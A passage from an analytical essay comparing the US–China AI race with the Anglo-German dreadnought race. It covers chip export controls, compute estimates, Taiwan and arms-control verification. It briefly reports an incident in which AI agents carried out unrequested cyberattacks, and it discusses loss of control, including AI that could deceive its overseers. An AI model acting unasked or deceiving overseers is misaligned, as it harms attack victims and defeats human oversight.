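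His reasoning resembles the British case for outbuilding Germany, but he never mentions the Anglo-German naval race or dreadnoughts. His main precedents are the Gulf War and nuclear weapons. He comes closest to the naval race with a quotation from Churchill about future bombs and a footnote on the Washington Naval Treaty, the 1922 agreement that limited battleships. He cites the treaty as a case where disarmament during rapid technical change reduced stability.

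Prasad and Welch give Washington much the same advice as Aschenbrenner, but they disagree about whether the AI race has a finish line. If it does, the naval race is a poor guide, because no number of dreadnoughts would have let Britain close the German shipyards for good. It would also make sense for the United States to spend almost anything for a few years and deal with the debt later. If there is no finish line, the spending has to continue indefinitely. Britain went through a constitutional crisis to pay for its eight ships, and even after Germany slowed down, Britain was still ordering five a year. A country that planned for a short race and found itself in a long one would run short of money and public patience.

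Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Aschenbrenner's own nuclear precedent gives some reason to doubt that such a finish line exists. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union built one, with a great deal of help from spies. But AI has begun to speed up its own development, which battleships could not do. If that continues, a short lead could grow instead of shrinking, and a finish line looks more plausible than it did in 2023. The leader would still have to keep its methods secret and turn its models into usable weapons before anyone copied them, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks American laboratories are bad at keeping secrets.

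### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei (2026) makes the most prominent recent argument for a lead, but also wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that progress has become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

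Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

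In the passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he argues, China could pull ahead, take the risks that American firms were avoiding, and perhaps "militarily dominate democracies". To protect this lead, he asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

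The events behind Amodei's call to slow down are all from 2026, and he cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The third step has the same problem as Churchill's naval holiday, because it asks the country in second place to slow down and stay there. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that Beijing will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Amodei's plan is stronger than Churchill's in one respect, because its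 first two steps do not need the rival's consent.

The argument needs a good estimate of how far ahead the United States is. Amodei said in December that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). That may well be right. But if the size of the lead determines how much caution a government can allow itself, one that overestimates its rival, as Britain did in 1909, will take too few precautions.

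### Three ways to lose

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing is itself the main danger. They expect it to create three risks, and describe the first two as familiar from earlier arms races.

The United States might be overtaken, since at most one country can win a race to superintelligence and nothing guarantees which. The naval race is a fair warning, mostly for the country that starts a race. Germany tried to pressure a richer Britain, provoked it into building faster, and lost. The United States has more chips than China, so it is not in Germany's position, but it could still provoke China into an effort that China would not otherwise make.

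A race might also lead to war. Governments could hand more military decisions to machines, and each side might misjudge the other's strength, as Kissinger feared. A country that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might strike first. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that such a strike might not happen, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

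The third risk, that humans lose control of AI, has no counterpart in 1906. A badly designed dreadnought endangered its crew, but it could not deceive the Admiralty or pursue aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely, so a race favors whoever takes less care. Racing also leaves less time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

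The risk of losing control of a superintelligence changes the value of winning. Britain had no reason to help Germany build better ships, but neither Washington nor Beijing gains if the other loses control. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to share what it learns about alignment, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

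They also criticize Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead to work on safety. He seems to assume, they write, that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington would then care about a safety regime. They see little sign that the Trump administration does, and they add that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home. The second assumption also looks like the weaker one in light of the naval record. Once Britain was ahead, it offered to pause only if Germany did, and otherwise kept building bigger ships. A lead gives a country room to be cautious, but someone still has to make it act cautiously, so Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and binding limits matter more to his case than the size of the lead does.

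### Is China racing?

The argument assumes that there is a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets out the evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industry. The state has not gathered the country's compute into one place, as a serious national push for AGI would require. The country's top planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Chinese investment is also smaller. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

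However, the Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are aiming for AGI. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to outdo him at his own speciality within a year. Liu writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He is talking about rival companies and his career, not the Chinese state, but he also says he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

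The sceptics have good evidence about government policy but weaker evidence about companies. Their evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article. Nor does it fully answer Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that the Communist Party was not yet taking AGI seriously and predicted that it would. His position has a problem, however, because a highly public American push to build AGI is one of the likelier things to make the party take it seriously.

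The United States has twice accelerated a weapons programme because it overestimated a rival's. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove scientists to urge and then join the Manhattan Project, but Germany had decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to do so. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By 1961 it could find only four, compared with about forty American ones, but the American build-up continued. Something similar may have happened on a small scale with AI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

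Two striking cases are not enough to show that governments usually imagine the races they think they are in. American intelligence also made the opposite mistake when it expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Britain did have a real rival in the 1900s. Germany had set the size of its fleet in law, so anyone could read how many battleships it planned to have. In 1909, British ministers misjudged how fast Germany was building them. An American government could make a similar mistake about China today by treating real competition between companies as proof of a state programme to reach superintelligence first.

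## The dreadnought precedent, computing power and chip export controls

In October 2026 Foreign Affairs published an essay on the US–China AI rivalry by the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. 虎嗅网 published a Chinese translation three days later as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that HMS Dreadnought made Britain's existing battle fleet obsolete, wiping out almost overnight a lead that had taken a century to build and giving Germany a chance to catch up. The Anglo-German naval race that followed nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, and the cost conflicted with the Liberal government's new social spending, such as the old-age pensions of 1908. They conclude that the AI race may be decided by who can pay for it, not by who builds AGI first.

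### How much of its lead Britain lost

The word "obsolete" overstates the dreadnought's effect. By the count in American Affairs, Britain had sixty-one battleships in 1906 and Germany thirty-one, a lead of nearly two to one. By the end of 1912, Britain had completed twenty-one dreadnoughts and Germany fourteen, or three to two. Britain's lead had shrunk, but Britain never had fewer finished dreadnoughts than Germany.

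How much Britain lost depends on what an older battleship was still worth. The ratios below assume, for simplicity, that neither navy had scrapped any by 1912. If the old ships counted for nothing, Britain still led by 1.5 to 1. If each was worth half a dreadnought, Britain had the equivalent of 51.5 dreadnoughts and Germany 29.5, a ratio of about 1.75 to 1. If each was worth a full dreadnought, the ratio was 1.8 to 1.

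The position was still uncomfortable. Counting only the new ships, Tirpitz briefly had exactly the two-thirds ratio his risk theory required, just as his government was running out of money to build more.

Britain's old fleet would have become obsolete even if Britain had not built Dreadnought. The US Congress authorised two all-big-gun battleships in March 1905, seven months before Britain laid down Dreadnought, and Japan was planning one as well. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also follow the familiar version of the story, which Epstein and other revisionist historians reject.

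### Who paid for it

The cost argument is stronger, although the dates make it less clear. Nearly half of the period from 1900 to 1914 came before Dreadnought was finished, and the Liberals cut the building programme in the years just after. The main conflict between spending on ships and spending on pensions came with the People's Budget of 1909.

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe a "trilemma" in which a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three. Edwardian Britain fits this fairly well. It kept its naval lead and its pensions but reduced its commitments by settling with France and Russia and giving way to the United States. It is unclear whether the United States would accept a similar bargain. In 2024 it spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion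 it spent on defence. In his June paper, Ferguson turns this comparison into a "law" that a great power paying more for interest than for defence will not stay great for long.

Andrew Watt, who writes on European economic policy, objects that the essay confuses debts with real resources. He argues that debt in a government's own currency requires prudent management but is not a crushing burden. This is a good reply to Ferguson's law, but it weakens the essay as a whole less, because the United States could run short of real resources such as electricity, skilled workers and chip factories however easily it borrows.

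A larger difference is that taxpayers bought the dreadnoughts, while investors are buying most of the chips. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Privately funded data centres don't compete with pensions for government money, but unlike dreadnoughts they have to earn a profit. Ferguson takes the upper estimate of what four large American companies may invest over five years, $9 trillion. A 10 per cent return would mean $900 billion of profit a year, which he thinks would require $2.7 trillion of revenue. An American equivalent of the 1909 budget crisis would therefore probably start in the stock market.

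### What could devalue a lead in compute

HMS Dreadnought made Britain's lead in older battleships less valuable because nobody could convert those ships to the new type and German yards could build it too. A lead in installed compute would lose value the same way if a new kind of chip made today's chips nearly useless and China could manufacture it.

Ordinary progress already makes older chips count for less. Ferguson suggests that the computing power a dollar buys may double every 12 to 16 months. At that rate, the same money would buy eight to sixteen times as much after four years. Old chips keep working, but a country that stopped buying new ones would soon lose most of its lead. The capacity to make or buy the next generation lasts longer, just as Britain's shipyards outlasted its old fleet. China is far behind in this capacity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in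 May, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

A more efficient way of training models would not by itself close the gap between the United States and China. If the United States has eleven units of compute and China has one, a method that makes every chip ten times as productive gives them the equivalent of 110 and ten, so the ratio stays the same. The lead would shrink if extra compute stopped producing better models, or if China found the method first and kept it secret. Anthropic argues that efficiency improvements instead favor the side with more compute, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find more of these improvements.

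Compute can also lose value when something else it depends on runs short. American companies gain nothing from chips they cannot power. According to Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, the United States has the best chips but an ageing grid, while China has plenty of electricity but lacks the chips.

The most immediate threat to the American lead is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and says it gives them near-frontier models at a fraction of the cost. It puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead, even though the United States has many times as many chips. Anthropic attributes this narrow lead to distillation and chip smuggling. They probably explain part of it, but compute probably also matters somewhat less than its advocates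 think.

### The current controls

The export controls date from October 2022 and have changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

At the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for the previous eighteen months, although Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap.

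A Chinese company could still legally train its models on American chips rented in, say, Malaysia, because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that took effect on 19 November to stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Regulators add up data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have ninety days to get a licence.

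The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. Because the rule requires licences rather than banning exports, a future administration could tighten or relax the policy by changing how many licences it grants.

Anthropic makes the fullest recent case for these controls. It argues that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party automate repression that now depends on human enforcers, and could give China a military advantage. Like Rendall and colleagues, it expects a close race to make developers careless about safety. If the United States closes the loopholes and stops distillation, Anthropic thinks it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. One study it cites estimates that the United States would then have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector.

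The paper came out six months before the November rule, which does much of what the paper recommended on rented chips. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it wants Washington to restrict. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". That is too harsh about whether the controls make a difference, since Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who say they do. One called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The evidence that the controls would produce a lead of a year or two is much weaker.

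### Outbuilding a rival and denying it the means

Anthropic does not mention the naval race, and Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt use Dreadnought to make a point about cost, not export controls. The comparison with the controls is also awkward. Britain answered the German fleet mainly by building more ships and left Germany free to build as many as it could afford, whereas the United States is trying both to build more computing power than China and to keep China from getting the chips needed to build its own.

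Britain had little it could withhold from Germany. Germany had more steel than Britain, and Krupp supplied its guns and armour. Britain itself relied on Krupp's process to make Dreadnought's armour. The steam turbine was a British invention that German builders used under licence, but Germany's first dreadnoughts ran on older piston engines. Nickel came largely from Canada, then part of the British Empire, and from New Caledonia, which belonged to France. An embargo on turbines and nickel might have made German ships slower and more expensive, but it would not have stopped Germany from building them.

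Britain controlled the main channels of world trade, finance and communication. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt list its coaling stations, the Suez Canal, the undersea telegraph cables and the London money market. These were powerful tools in wartime, and Britain used its command of trade against Germany from 1914, but it could not use them to halt work in a German shipyard in peacetime. The United States is much better placed. Nvidia designs the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. But because TSMC and ASML are foreign, Washington needs its partners' help. Ferguson doubts that it can count on a Dutch company to enforce American sanctions while relations with Europe are in disarray.

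The usual objection to denying a rival chips is that it drives the rival to make its own. Cai Cuihong thinks this is already happening. Anthropic replies that China launched its big chip programmes before the controls began, and that these programmes have made little progress on the hardest steps. Both can be right, since China wanted its own chips anyway and the controls have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy them even while they are worse. Germany's experience suggests that a determined state can build an industry quickly, but Germany made its battleships from things its industry already knew how to produce.

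### The danger over Taiwan

Denial could also provoke a rival to use force, which Ferguson treats as the central danger in his June paper. He compares the present with the American atomic monopoly of August 1945 to August 1949. As evidence he cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software flaws without help. China could not match it when selected American organisations began using it in April 2026. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and decide to act before the gap widened.

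China's obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC. It might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist. Ferguson believes such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume, partly because the war with Iran has used up so many American munitions.

In Ferguson's precedent, the Soviet Union did not go to war with the United States during the American monopoly, which he attributes to American restraint that he no longer expects. But it did blockade the western half of Berlin in 1948, a move much closer to his customs scheme than to an invasion. He is less convincing when he argues that the old threat to destroy TSMC's factories is hollow because the United States relies on them. If China had already taken the factories, the United States would already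 have lost most of their benefit and would have less reason to spare them.

Still, the export controls make this problem worse. The better they work, the more China would gain by controlling the factories that make the chips it cannot buy. Ferguson proposes arms control and argues that China should want it now because it is behind. But as he acknowledges, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. Germany also rejected Churchill's proposed pause in warship building while it was behind Britain. China would need something in return, and access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer.

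### Counting ships and counting chips

Any agreed limit on compute would need a way to measure it. Estimates of the American lead in compute already vary far more than estimates of the British lead in dreadnoughts in 1914 did.

| Estimate | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | AI chips in each country, end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| Cai | Shares of the world's high-end AI compute | 5 to 1 |
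| Foreign Affairs | Shares of world AI compute that each country's companies control | 7 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Compute available if Washington tightens its controls | 11 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |

The lowest estimate of the American lead comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which estimated 14.3 million American AI chips against 4.6 million Chinese. This estimate counts weak and powerful chips equally, as some tables of battleships do with ships. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. His figures count chips by owner, regardless of location. The eleven-to-one figure is a forecast that depends on stricter rules, but Ferguson treats it as an existing American advantage.

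Warships were much easier to count than chips are. A dreadnought spent years in one of a few known yards, and nobody could hide it once it was afloat. Britain could therefore correct its mistaken estimate of 1909 within a couple of years by counting the ships. This also made Churchill's 1912 promise to build two ships for every extra German one practical, since Britain could wait until Germany began an extra ship and still have time to respond.

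Chips are small, and smugglers can move them in days. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a research firm's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that would be around a million H100s, a number equal to more than a fifth of CSIS's estimate of the Chinese total. Errors of that size in counting chips would make it hard to enforce a cap on how many a country owns.

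Such a cap would also restrict AI development less each year, because a fixed number of chips can train better models as methods improve, whereas a fixed number of dreadnoughts could not become a larger fleet. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, since the same ones can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt would instead restrict models capable of cyberattacks or of designing biological weapons, but they concede that supervision would be difficult.

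Limits on computing power would be easiest to verify at the largest data centres. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough of its compute in one effort. Concentrated compute is also the hardest kind to hide, because a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as a city and its chips come from very few factories. Two governments could probably check a limit on the largest sites with satellites, power records and inspections. But they may resist inspections. Tirpitz refused to let British attachés into his shipyards to count hulls, even though everyone would see the ships within three years, and an inspector could learn much more inside a data centre than the attachés could have learned by counting hulls.
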